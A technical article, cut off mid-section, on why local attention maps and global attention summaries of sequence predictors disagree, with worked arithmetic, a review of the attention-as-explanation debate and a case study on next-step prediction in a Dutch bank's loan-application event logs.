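# Local and global attention explanations of sequence predictors, and why they disagree

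## Attention maps, attention summaries and why they can differ

A sequence predictor is a model that makes a prediction from an ordered list of inputs, such as the words of a sentence, the events in a loan application, hourly measurements from a hospital patient or the genes active in a cell. It may predict the next item in the list, a class (this review is negative) or a future value such as next week's sales. Many of these models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each input a number called its attention weight. The mechanism multiplies each input's representation by its weight, adds the results and passes the sum to the rest of the model. Because the weights usually add up to 1, they look like shares of importance, and researchers have long read them as explanations.

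An attention map shows the attention weights for one prediction. An attention summary pools the weights over many predictions, usually by averaging. A class summary pools only predictions that share a predicted or true class. The map serves as a local explanation of why the model made one prediction, and the summary serves as a global explanation of how the model behaves over a dataset or a class. The two can highlight different inputs. For example, blood pressure may rank first in a hospital model's summary while nearly all the weight in one patient's map is on a single lab result, even though neither contains an error.

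The phrases "local attention" and "global attention" name architectures rather than kinds of explanation. With local attention, a position can give weight only to a window of nearby positions, while with global attention it can give weight to the whole sequence. Both architectures yield attention maps and attention summaries.

### How a model computes the weights

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use a form called scaled dot-product attention. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, write it out for a small text classifier. The model multiplies the representation of each input $t$ by learned matrices to get a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The position that gathers the information supplies another vector, the query $q$. Then

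$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp\left(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{u=1}^{T}\exp\left(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d}\right)}, \qquad \tilde v = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t v_t .$$

Here $T$ is the number of inputs, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of input $t$, and $\tilde v$ is the weighted sum passed to the rest of the model. The dot product $q^\top k_t$ scores how well input $t$ matches the query. The softmax function takes the exponential of each scaled score, which makes it positive, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1. With three inputs whose scaled scores are 2.08, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 8, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Older models built on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, often compute the score with a small neural layer instead of a dot product, but they use the same softmax step.

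The weights must sum to 1, so an input's weight can fall simply because another input with a high score was added to the sequence. The weights are also never negative, so a word that pushes the prediction for a review towards "positive" and a word that pushes it towards "negative" can both have a weight of 0.4.

Each layer of a transformer runs several of these computations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and each one is called an attention head. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model used in the experiments of *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 16 layers of 32 heads, which makes 512 sets of weights at every position. A single map has to combine these sets, and Lopardo and colleagues point out that the two usual methods, taking the mean or the maximum over heads, can give very different results. Suppose three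 heads give input A weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and give input B weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean ranks B first (0.43 against 0.37), while the maximum ranks A first (0.9 against 0.6). Either result is still an attention map, because all the numbers come from one prediction.

### From maps to summaries

Write $\alpha_i^{(n)}$ for the weight of input $i$ in prediction $n$. The plain attention summary over $N$ predictions, and the class summary for a class $c$, are

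$$\bar\alpha_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_i^{(n)}, \qquad \bar\alpha_i^{(c)} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n:\,\hat y_n = c}\alpha_i^{(n)},$$

where $\hat y_n$ is the class that the model predicted and $N_c$ is the number of times it predicted $c$. Replacing $\hat y_n$ with the true class $y_n$, and counting accordingly, gives a different class summary whenever the model makes mistakes.

A model might predict from three events whether a parcel will arrive late. In 60 of 100 cases it predicts "late", with attention weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and in the other 40 it predicts "on time", with weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). When the cases are grouped by predicted class, the first event has a mean weight of 0.8 for "late" and 0.1 for "on time". If 45 of the 60 parcels and 5 of the 40 were actually late, grouping the same attention maps by true class gives the first event a mean weight of 0.73 for late parcels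 and 0.31 for those that were on time. The means by predicted class describe the model's behaviour when it makes a given prediction, while the means by true class also depend on its errors.

Some researchers instead group attention maps by outcome before averaging them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this for language models told not to use a certain word, comparing mean attention at the moment of decision between failures and successes. In the group of cases with most of the failures, the mention of the forbidden word received a mean weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These averages therefore do not separate failures from successes. The individual maps could still differ between the two outcomes, since two sets of quite different maps can have the same mean.

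A summary can also serve as a baseline to subtract from individual maps. The image models in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) gave weight to the same set of image patches in picture after picture. To remove this shared pattern, the researchers computed each layer's mean map over the dataset, subtracted it from the map for each picture and kept only the positive values. The resulting local explanation is relative to the dataset. It marks where a picture gets more attention than average and omits any patch that gets the same attention in every picture.

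### What averaging does to the maps

The 100 parcel predictions already show the most basic effect. Their overall mean is

$$0.6\,(0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1) + 0.4\,(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8) = (0.52,\,0.10,\,0.38).$$

No prediction has weights close to these. The model relies on either the first or the third event, if attention weights indicate reliance at all, but a reader of the summary would conclude that it usually combines the two, with somewhat more weight on the first. Class summaries avoid this problem here because each pattern happens to match one predicted class. If both patterns occurred within the "late" predictions, the class summary would blur them in the same way, which is why some methods group similar predictions before averaging. One can also measure how far each map lies from the mean, which at least shows whether the mean is a poor match for the individual maps.

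Averaging also makes attention look more diffuse than it is. The usual measure of spread is the entropy $H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$, in units called nats. It is 0 when one input has all the weight and, for three inputs, 1.10 when the weights are equal. Every one of the 100 parcel maps has an entropy of 0.64 nats. Their mean has 0.94. This is no accident of the numbers. Entropy is a concave function, and for any concave function Jensen's inequality gives

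$$H\left(\mathbb{E}[\alpha]\right) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[H(\alpha)\right],$$

so the entropy of the mean map is at least the mean entropy of the maps, and the two are equal only when all the maps are identical. The gap, 0.30 nats in this example, is itself a measure of how much the maps differ from one another.

Averaging attention across samples before computing its entropy is an easy mistake to make in code, and Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn against it in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. They studied TabPFN-2.5, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, to find which heads concentrate their attention. They computed the entropy for each sample and then averaged, noting that any error introduced by averaging first is an overestimate. They also divided by the largest possible entropy, the logarithm of the number of inputs, because their two datasets gave the model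 4 and 35 blocks of features, and raw entropies are not comparable across different numbers of inputs. For the same reason, raw entropies are not comparable across sequences of unequal length.

Averaging over a dataset can also rank rare inputs low. Suppose a fraud alert occurs in 5 of 100 sequences and gets a weight of 0.9 each time. If its absence counts as a weight of zero, its mean over all 100 sequences is 0.045, which ranks it below a routine event that gets 0.05 in every sequence. Averaging only over the sequences in which the alert occurs gives 0.9. Both figures are correct. The first is the alert's share of the model's attention over the whole dataset, and the second is its typical weight when it occurs. The second is less stable because it is based on only five sequences. A ranked list of "most attended events" therefore depends heavily on which denominator its author chose, and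 readers often cannot tell from the plot which one that was.

The last effect comes from the index $i$ in the formulas. An average over predictions makes sense only if "input $i$" means the same thing in each of them, so when sequences differ in length, we have to choose how to number the positions. Suppose one sequence has 4 events and another has 8, and in each the last event gets a weight of 0.7 while the others share the remaining 0.3 equally. If we count positions from the end, the last event has a mean weight of 0.7, and the summary has the same peak as the individual maps. If we count from the start, the last events fall at positions 4 and 8. With absent positions counted as zero, the mean is 0.37 at position 4 and 0.35 at position 8, so the summary shows two medium peaks where each map has one tall one. Counting from the end would cause the same problem if the model put most of its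 weight on the first event. Averaging by event type instead of position avoids the problem but loses the order of events.

### Does attention explain predictions at all?

All four effects are arithmetic and would appear even if the weights were random numbers with no bearing on the output. Whether a map and a summary agree is therefore a separate question from whether either is faithful, meaning that it matches what drives the model's output.

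Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires an intervention, which means removing or changing something and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution (a score for how much each input contributed) as faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance if the scores predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. The interventions must also be valid, which for masking means that the model's training included masked inputs. Because faithfulness is relative to the interventions, an explanation can be faithful for word deletion but not for some other change.

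Under such a definition, the maps and the summary can disagree even when all are faithful, and they can agree when none are. If the effect of removing an event in the parcel model equalled its weight, removing the first event would change the output by 0.8 in 60 cases and by 0.1 in 40, an average of 0.52. The maps would be faithful to the single predictions and the summary to the average effect, but they would still disagree. In a model whose attention weights are always equal, each map is identical to the summary for sequences of the same length, but neither contains any information about which inputs matter.

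*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the modern dispute over attention. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks that read text in both directions on tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. They compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in a word's representation, and by leave-one-out, which deletes each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets and classes, mean correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

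That contrast suggests where the trouble lies. In a recurrent network the representation at the position of one word already carries information about its neighbours, so a weight on the position is not a weight on the word. (Transformers have the same difficulty, since inputs mix from layer to layer.)

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative film review, the original map put heavy weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the model's score at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random moved the score by a median of only 0.006. Searching systematically, they found very different maps that gave nearly the same output for a large share of examples. Diabetes was an exception. Changing the weights altered the output substantially when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, but usually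 not when it predicted no diabetes. They attributed this to a few words that identify the positive cases. A single figure for how faithful this model's attention is would therefore average over two classes that behave differently, much as an attention summary does. They also conceded that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth.

The same year, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set aside how earlier layers had mixed the words. They changed chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the classification changed. In models that attend over the sentences of a document, erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in 9 to 14 percent of test cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 2 to 5 percent for a random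 sentence. The decision usually stayed the same, perhaps partly because a document about sport, for example, tends to signal sport in several sentences. For most of their models that use context, removing items in order of gradient rather than attention flipped the decision with fewer removals in more than half of the test cases. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected, among other things, that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights locally, text by text, without requiring that a single model could produce all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead worked globally, training a rival model to match the original's predictions across the dataset while keeping its attention as different as possible. Such models exist, but their weights could not differ from the original's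 as much as the text-by-text weights did unless the models matched its predictions less closely.

They then gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival weights. On the diabetes notes, it scored 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the rival weights, but on a dataset about anaemia the two tied. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter for the task. This is a weaker property than faithfulness to a single prediction, and the paper distinguishes the two. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a person, without being faithful. Attention provides an explanation, but not necessarily the only one.

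They also tested whether learned attention improved predictions by fixing all attention weights at equal values. This lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles, so there was little for an attention map to explain on the news data.

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) returned to the correlation test with newer tools, comparing attention with five attribution methods on five datasets. The mean τ between attention and each method ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 for DistilBERT, a small transformer, and from 0.01 to 0.32 for a recurrent network. These results look worse for attention than those from 2019. On DistilBERT, however, the five methods hardly agreed with each other either, except for pairs that work in largely the same way. LIME and DeepLIFT, for instance, had a τ of 0.003 on pairs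 of questions from Quora. In one example the methods highlighted roughly the same words but still had an average τ of 0.01, because they ordered the unimportant words differently. Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement with other methods does not show whether an explanation is valid. That seems right, and it removes the correlation half of the original case against attention but not the half based on interventions.

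Lopardo and colleagues supplied a mathematical reason for the mismatch. In their one-layer model the output is an average over heads of sums in which each token contributes

$$\alpha_t \, W_\ell v_t ,$$

where $W_\ell$ is the final linear layer. The attention weight is only the first factor. If $W_\ell v_t$ is zero, a token with a weight of 0.8 contributes nothing, and if it is negative the token counts against the predicted class. They proved that explanations from gradients and from LIME both take the second factor into account. A map of $\alpha_t$ alone leaves it out, and so does any average of such maps. The proofs cover a single layer, and later layers only add further steps between the weight and the output.

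Researchers have since mostly stopped seeking a general verdict on whether attention weights explain predictions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, accept that the plain mean over heads is unreliable and learn how much each head should count. They remove random parts of the input for a set of training examples, record the effect on the model's text and fit one coefficient per head to predict it. The resulting attributions match those from methods that repeat the removals for every new example, with far less computation. The weights evidently contain usable information that is lost in a plain mean over heads. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, likewise use attention as one part of an explanation, combining the weights with gradients before computing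 local scores for each token.

Direct tests of whether attention weights are faithful have given conflicting results in 2026. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for irregular time series, masked either the three most attended or the three least attended variables for each forecast. Masking the most attended ones clearly worsened the forecasts, and the paper calls the weights faithful. This conclusion is based on the mean change in error over a held-out set, so it supports attention maps in general, but the top variables may still have hardly mattered in some individual forecasts.

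*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examines detectors of fake speech. For the same attention mechanism, the correlation in the intervention test was 0.62 in the PA setting and −0.28 in the LA setting, where it was not statistically significant. The map was numerically stable in both settings. In the LA setting, one branch of the model consistently received attention even though removing it lowered the error. Stability from case to case makes a map and a summary agree, so their agreement cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

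Summaries of heads have the same problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes early experiments in which the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important for the task. When TabPFN had to compute a simple product and sum, Gupta and colleagues found two heads in its first layer with the same low average entropy, 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching off one of them had the largest effect of any head in the model, while switching off the other had almost no effect.

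## A loan-application predictor: one prediction, right or wrong, against its class

Unlike the invented parcels, this example uses real loan applications at a Dutch bank. In *Building Interpretable Models for Business Process Prediction*, Wickramanayake, He and colleagues (2021) trained two attention models to predict the next step in an application. They published individual attention maps and class summaries for both correct and wrong predictions, so we can check whether a map looks different when the model is wrong.

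### Event logs and the prediction task

Many companies' software keeps an event log of the work it supports. Each event records an activity, such as sending an offer, with a timestamp and usually a resource, meaning the person or program that did it. The events of one loan application make up a case, and in time order they form its trace. A prefix is the first part of a trace, up to some event. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Methods for Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2023) defines next-event prediction as learning a function from each event in a trace to the event that follows it.

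The log comes from the BPI Challenge 2012, part of a series of public contests in analysing such data, and contains 13,087 applications from about six months. Activity names start with A for the application, O for the offer or W for work items. Case 173688, a request for 20,000 euros, began with A_SUBMITTED at 08:38:44 on 1 October 2011. A_PARTLYSUBMITTED followed a third of a second later and A_PREACCEPTED within a minute. The log lists resource 112 for all three events.

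The researchers kept only completed activities, which left 164,506 events of 23 kinds, or about 12.6 per case. They made a prefix ending at each event and gave the models three attributes of every event in it: the activity, the role of whoever performed it and the time since the case began. On the full log, the two models reached accuracies of 78.6 and 77.7 percent, compared with 63.4 to 79.8 percent for nine earlier results. The researchers assigned prefixes to the training and test sets at random, so the first six events of an application could be in one set and the first seven in the other. This overlap may have inflated the two models' accuracies.

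### Two ways to weight events and attributes

Both models compute an event attention $\alpha_i$ for each event $i$ in the prefix and an attribute attention $\beta_{ij}$ for each attribute value $j$ of that event. The event attentions come from a softmax, so they sum to 1. The attribute attentions come from a tanh, so they lie between −1 and 1. Both kinds of attention rely on bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read the prefix forwards and backwards.

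The shared model joins the three attributes of event $i$ into one vector $v_i$, in which learned lists of numbers (embeddings) stand for the activity and the role. It then computes

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(w_\alpha^\top h_i + b_\alpha\right), \qquad \beta_i = \tanh\left(W_\beta\, g_i + b_\beta\right), \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \alpha_i\,(\beta_i \odot v_i).$$

Here $h_i$ and $g_i$ are the outputs of two LSTMs at event $i$, $l$ is the length of the prefix, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A final layer turns $c$ into a probability for each possible next activity.

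The specialised model replaces the embeddings with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the place reserved for the activity or role that occurred and a 0 everywhere else. Three separate LSTMs produce the attribute attentions for activity ($a$), role ($r$) and time ($t$):

$$u_i = \left[\,\beta^a_i \odot v^a_i\,;\; \beta^r_i \odot v^r_i\,;\; \beta^t_i\, v^t_i\,\right], \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{l} \alpha_i\, u_i .$$

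A fourth LSTM reads $u_1,\dots,u_l$ and produces the event attentions.

The local explanation is the product $\alpha_i\beta_{ij}$. If an event has an attention of 0.5 and its role has an attribute attention of 0.8, the role gets a feature weight of 0.4. In the specialised model the weight is easy to read off, because each activity and role has its own entry. For the shared model, the researchers took the entry whose number matched the activity's number in the vocabulary. That step is doubtful, because a learned embedding can spread an activity over all its entries, so the seventh entry has no special link to the seventh activity. Some of the disagreement between the two models may come from how the researchers read the shared model's weights.

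The global explanation is a class summary for one target activity at one decision point, an activity after which the process can branch. The paper gives no formula for the pooling. In its discussion of errors, it also uses "target" for the predicted activity in the 2012 log but for the actual next activity in a second log from 2017, so it is unclear whether wrong predictions are included in the summary of the predicted class or of the actual class.

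### A decision point with little to go on

After A_PREACCEPTED, the bank may accept, cancel or decline the application, fill in missing information or fix problems with the incoming request. Both models predicted only filling in information and fixing problems. For "W_Filling in information for the application", both class summaries put a high weight on role_112 as the performer of the last event.

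The maps of one correct prediction and one wrong prediction also had their weight there. The prefix for the wrong prediction was A_SUBMITTED, A_PARTLYSUBMITTED and A_PREACCEPTED, all by role_112, and the bank then apparently accepted the application. The two models had assigned probabilities of 0.56 and 0.54 to the wrong answer, which was about as confident as they ever were in this prediction.

Wickramanayake and colleagues trace the weak predictions to the data. Nearly all applications have the same sequence of activities this early in the process. Every application that does not go on to "W_Fixing incoming lead" has role_112, probably an automated agent, at this stage. The role therefore rules out one branch, and the model predicts the most common of the remaining ones.

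On this account the maps correctly identify what the model used, but they cannot show whether the prediction is right. More data would not change this, because an attention map depends only on the prefix. If two applications have the same activities, roles and times, the model must produce the same map and the same prediction for both. If the bank then accepts one and asks for more information on the other, one prediction is correct and the other wrong, even though their maps are identical. In practice the elapsed times differ a little, but this evidently did not help the models much.

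The probability of 0.55 shows how uncertain the models are, but the attention map does not, because event attentions sum to 1 whether a prediction is nearly certain or close to a guess. A user who sees only the map could easily take a large weight on role_112 for strong evidence.

The class summary for "W_Fixing incoming lead" put a high weight on elapsed time instead, and the models identified this class with perfect precision and recall. The researchers' explanation is that many different people handle these applications, so the model cannot rely on one role and uses time. Averaging the maps could also produce the high weight on time. Suppose 20 roles are equally common in this class, and every map puts 0.6 on whichever role is present and 0.3 on elapsed time. If the summary counts an absent role as zero, each role averages 0.03 and elapsed time averages 0.3. Time would then rank first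 in the summary even though role ranked first in every map. The paper shows no individual map for this class, so both explanations remain possible.

### Following up an offer

Later in the process, the bank sends an offer (O_SENT) and phones the customer until the customer returns it (O_SENT_BACK) or it lapses. The decision point is "W_Calling for sent offers", and by then the prefixes contain much more information.

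For predictions of O_SENT_BACK, the specialised model's class summary gave the most weight to the last O_SENT, but also highlighted the follow-up calls and the elapsed time. Its maps for single predictions concentrated more on the last O_SENT, for both the correct prediction and the wrong one. The shared model's summary gave the most weight to the last three calls. Wickramanayake and colleagues prefer the specialised model's explanation because it fits the process better, since a customer can only return an offer that the bank has sent. Their argument is about plausibility, and the shared model may actually have used the calls. Its accuracy was also slightly higher.

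The summary may be broader than the maps because the model used the calls and the elapsed time in other applications, which would make the two published maps atypical. Averaging by position could also broaden the summary. The number of calls after the offer varies, so O_SENT sits at different positions even when counted from the end, and the average spreads its peak over several of them. Two maps are too few to tell which explanation is correct, but the full set would be enough.

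For the opposite outcome, O_CANCELLED_DECLINED, both models' summaries emphasised elapsed time and repeated calls close to the decision point. This pattern fits a bank giving up on a customer who never replies.

### How errors disappear into a class summary

A class summary can describe the correct predictions well and the wrong ones badly. Suppose a model predicts O_SENT_BACK 100 times and is right 90 times. In the correct predictions O_SENT gets a weight of 0.7, and in the wrong ones it gets 0.1. The mean is

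$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.64 .$$

This is close to the weight in a correct prediction and more than six times the weight in a wrong one. Anyone who looks only at the summary would conclude that the model nearly always relies on the offer. Printing separate means for correct and wrong predictions would reveal the difference, but a bank can do this only for past cases, whose outcomes it knows.

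Results from the 2017 log, which comes from a later version of the same loan process, give little support to the idea that wrong predictions have unusual maps. If they did, the bank could flag any new application whose map is far from its class summary. At the decision point O_Returned, the models often predicted A_Incomplete or "W_Validate Application" when the correct answer was O_Accepted. Wickramanayake and colleagues show one error of each kind, and both maps closely resembled the class summary of the wrongly predicted activity. The specialised model's map for a correct prediction of O_Accepted, however, differed from its class summary. The summary emphasised the third and fourth events, while the map spread its weight over many features.

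In these examples, a rule that flags unusual maps would have passed both errors and flagged the correct prediction. Three maps are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a close match to a class summary may mean only that the model made its usual prediction in its usual way.

In *Graph Grounded Cross Attention Transformer Neural Network*, Wang and Damiani (2026) extend the comparison to whole sequences with GGATN, a more recent model that generates a complete trace from a start time and a length instead of predicting one next step from a prefix. Its graph has one node for each activity and links for the transitions in the log. Other researchers build such graphs from the attention maps themselves. In GGATN, each position in the sequence gives attention weights to the other positions and, in a later step, to the activities in the graph.

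Wang and Damiani compare two generated sequences, averaging the weights over heads. The first, from the BPI20 log, has nine events, and the model predicted all of them correctly. Its attention to the graph was still spread over many activities, with high entropy. The second, from the Sepsis log, has 16 events, several of which the model got wrong. The activities that really occurred in this sequence consistently received more attention than the others. Even at the wrong positions, the weights on the true and the predicted activity stayed within a fairly narrow range. They conclude that the errors arise later, when the model combines this information with the rest of the sequence and chooses a path.

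The comparison shows that a correct sequence can have diffuse attention and that a partly wrong one can have attention on relevant activities. But the two sequences come from different logs with different sets of activities, so the comparison cannot show how errors affect attention. Comparing a correct and a wrong sequence from the same log would be a better test.

Their pooled results are also easy to misread. Averaged by position in the sequence, attention fell mostly on activities that the process graph permits as the next step in the log BPI13I, but mostly on activities that it does not permit in BPI20. However, BPI20 has 29 activities, so if three are permitted at some point, evenly spread attention would put only 0.10 on those three and 0.90 on the rest. In both logs, the average weights on the true and the chosen next activity were almost identical. This is expected if most choices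 are correct, since the two are the same activity whenever the choice is correct, and it would hide a large gap at the wrong positions, as the mean of 0.64 does.

### Separate models for global and local explanations

In 2023 Wickramanayake, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Generating multi-level explanations for process outcome predictions*, turned from the next step to the final outcome of an application, successful or unsuccessful. This time they obtained the global and local explanations from different models:

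- Logistic regression provides the global explanation. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. The features describe the whole prefix, such as the number of follow-up calls.
- An attention-based LSTM similar to the 2021 models provides local explanations in terms of single events.
- A new network, XD²-net, provides local explanations in terms of the whole-prefix features. For each application an LSTM computes a weight $\theta_i$ for every feature, and the importance of feature $i$ is $\theta_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is fixed after training.

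After 15 events, the local models predicted that application 202596 would be unsuccessful. XD²-net gave the most importance to the seven follow-ups on the offer. The attention model gave the most weight to the total elapsed time, followed by the last follow-up and the role that performed it. In the global explanation, the main reasons for failure were cancelled offers and a long average task duration, and follow-ups had marginal influence. According to the paper, the attention model's explanation contradicts the global one.

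Part of the difference may arise because the explanations come from three models, trained independently on different features. The researchers acknowledge that each explanation may be faithful to its own model but not to the others. A disagreement of this kind provides little evidence about how local and global explanations themselves differ.

But even a logistic regression, which is simple to interpret, could produce the same pattern. Suppose its coefficient is 1.0 for each cancelled offer and 0.2 for each follow-up, so cancelled offers rank first globally. For an application with seven follow-ups and no cancelled offer yet, the follow-ups add 1.4 to the score and cancellations add nothing, which reverses the ranking. The rankings differ because a coefficient is the effect of one more event, while a local contribution also depends on how many of those events the application has.

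The researchers also averaged XD²-net's local explanations over all applications and compared the top five features with those of the logistic regression. At least one feature matched in each of ten comparisons, and seven had a match within the top two. This is weak agreement, because if there are 20 features, two top fives drawn at random share at least one about 81 percent of the time.

A second test removed features one at a time, starting with the least important, and retrained the model after each removal. For the 2012 log with 10, 15 or 20 events observed, when features were ranked by the averaged local explanations, removing even one shifted the predicted probability by more than 0.1 in the typical case. With the logistic regression's own ranking, the features could be reduced to 16 of 20, 16 of 21 and 7 of 21, respectively, within the same limit. When the limit was raised to 0.2,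 three or four features were enough for the averaged explanations. Wickramanayake and colleagues suggest that a feature with low average importance may still strongly affect the predictions for some applications. That is plausible, because the average covers very different maps. But the test does not isolate the effect of averaging, since the models also differ and retraining lets the remaining features compensate for the missing one.

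### Does being part of the model make attention faithful?

Neither paper tested whether the highlighted events drive the predictions. The 2021 paper argues that the explanations must be faithful because they come from "the intrinsic properties of the model itself", and the 2023 paper gives the same reason for not assessing faithfulness. The model does compute and use the numbers behind the explanations, but the formulas show why this is not enough to establish faithfulness.

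In the specialised model, the score of next activity $k$, before the final layer turns scores into probabilities, is

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{i}\sum_{j} U_{kj}\,\alpha_i\,\beta_{ij}\,x_{ij},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the input value and $U_{kj}$ is a learned weight in the final layer. The explanation keeps $\alpha_i\beta_{ij}$ and drops the other two factors, much like the gap that Lopardo and colleagues found in transformers. If $U_{kj}$ is 2 for O_SENT_BACK and −1 for O_CANCELLED_DECLINED, an O_SENT with a feature weight of 0.56 raises the first score by 1.12 and lowers the second by 0.56. Wickramanayake and colleagues chose tanh so that the sign would show whether a feature counts for or against a decision, but the sign also depends on $U_{kj}$.

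Dropping $x_{ij}$ can matter even more. In the 2023 paper, the attention model predicted that application 185461 would succeed, and its explanation ranked "time elapsed at event 1" first, with a weight of 0.64. That feature's value was 0 days, as it must be at the start of a case. If the network combines its inputs as the formula above does, the feature adds nothing to the score, whatever its attention weight.

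The attention values are also a problem, because the LSTMs compute them from the whole prefix. An event with almost no weight can still change the prediction by changing the weights of other events. For all three predicted successes that the 2023 paper discusses in detail, the attention model's explanation pointed to the first event. Applications begin in much the same way, so the first event alone can hardly explain why these succeed and others fail. The information probably came from later events and reached the output through the attention values. Similarly, the shared model's summary for "W_Validate Application" in the 2017 log gave the most weight to O_Returned, the decision point, which every prefix in the comparison contains. The 2021 paper questions whether this can be a valid reason for a particular prediction.

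The explanations for the loan data may still be right, and interventions could test them. At A_PREACCEPTED, one could replace role_112 with another role and leave the times unchanged. If the role keeps the model from predicting "W_Fixing incoming lead", the prediction should switch to that step. If elapsed time matters more, the prediction should stay the same. For O_SENT_BACK, one could mask the last O_SENT and each follow-up call, one at a time, and compare how far the probability falls.

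Two newer methods for business processes build such interventions into their local explanations. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) gives an LSTM an extra output that scores every input feature. During training, the method keeps the features that score above 0.5, replaces the others with randomly drawn values and penalises the network if the kept features no longer suffice for the prediction. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) estimates how far each event is causally responsible for a single prediction, using a method that works for any model.

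Pooling such results still requires units that mean the same thing in different cases. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) divides each prefix into segments at points where the usual flow of activities shifts. It then computes a Shapley value for each segment, which is the segment's effect averaged over all subsets of the other segments. Explanations by single event were slightly more faithful, but explanations by segment were easier to understand. Segments were comparable from case to case in logs with moderate variation, but in highly variable logs they became very small and specific to each case, which leaves little to average across cases.

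## Merging individual attention maps into one graph of a business process

Attention maps from different cases are convenient to pool by activity name, because the names stay the same from case to case while the segments differ. *Attention Please* (Käppel, Ackermann and colleagues, 2024) uses the names to merge a model's attention maps into a single directed graph. An arrow from one activity to another means that the first matters when the model predicts the second.

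The predictor is a small transformer with four attention heads. It reads only the activity names in a prefix, not roles or times, and outputs a probability for each possible next activity. It was trained separately on each of eight event logs, which contain between 4 and 24 activities. One is the 2012 loan log, and three are filtered versions of it. The others are Helpdesk, Sepsis and two logs from the 2013 BPI Challenge, BPIC13-I (incidents) and BPIC13_CP (closed problems).

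In this transformer, every event in the prefix has its own query, so each head produces a square matrix of weights instead of a single row. Row $i$ contains the attention weights from event $i$ to each event in the prefix, and column $j$ contains the weights from each event to event $j$.

### Checking that attention matters

Before building any graphs, Käppel and colleagues ran two checks. The first adapts the test in which Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all attention weights at equal values. For each log, Käppel and colleagues trained five pairs of models. One model in each pair learned its attention parameters as usual, while the other had them frozen at uniform values throughout training. They then compared the two models' attention and predictions on every test prefix, using

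$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar\alpha)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{TVD}(p_1,p_2)=\tfrac12\sum_{a}\left|p_1(a)-p_2(a)\right| .$$

The first measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the attention distributions $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\bar\alpha$ is the average of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for distributions that do not overlap. The second measure, the total variation distance, compares the predictions $p_1$ and $p_2$. If one model gives three activities probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2.

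If attention diverged greatly while predictions stayed close, that would count against attention as an explanation, as it did for Jain and Wallace. Käppel and colleagues did not find this pattern. On the full loan log, attention diverged noticeably, but the predictions also changed.

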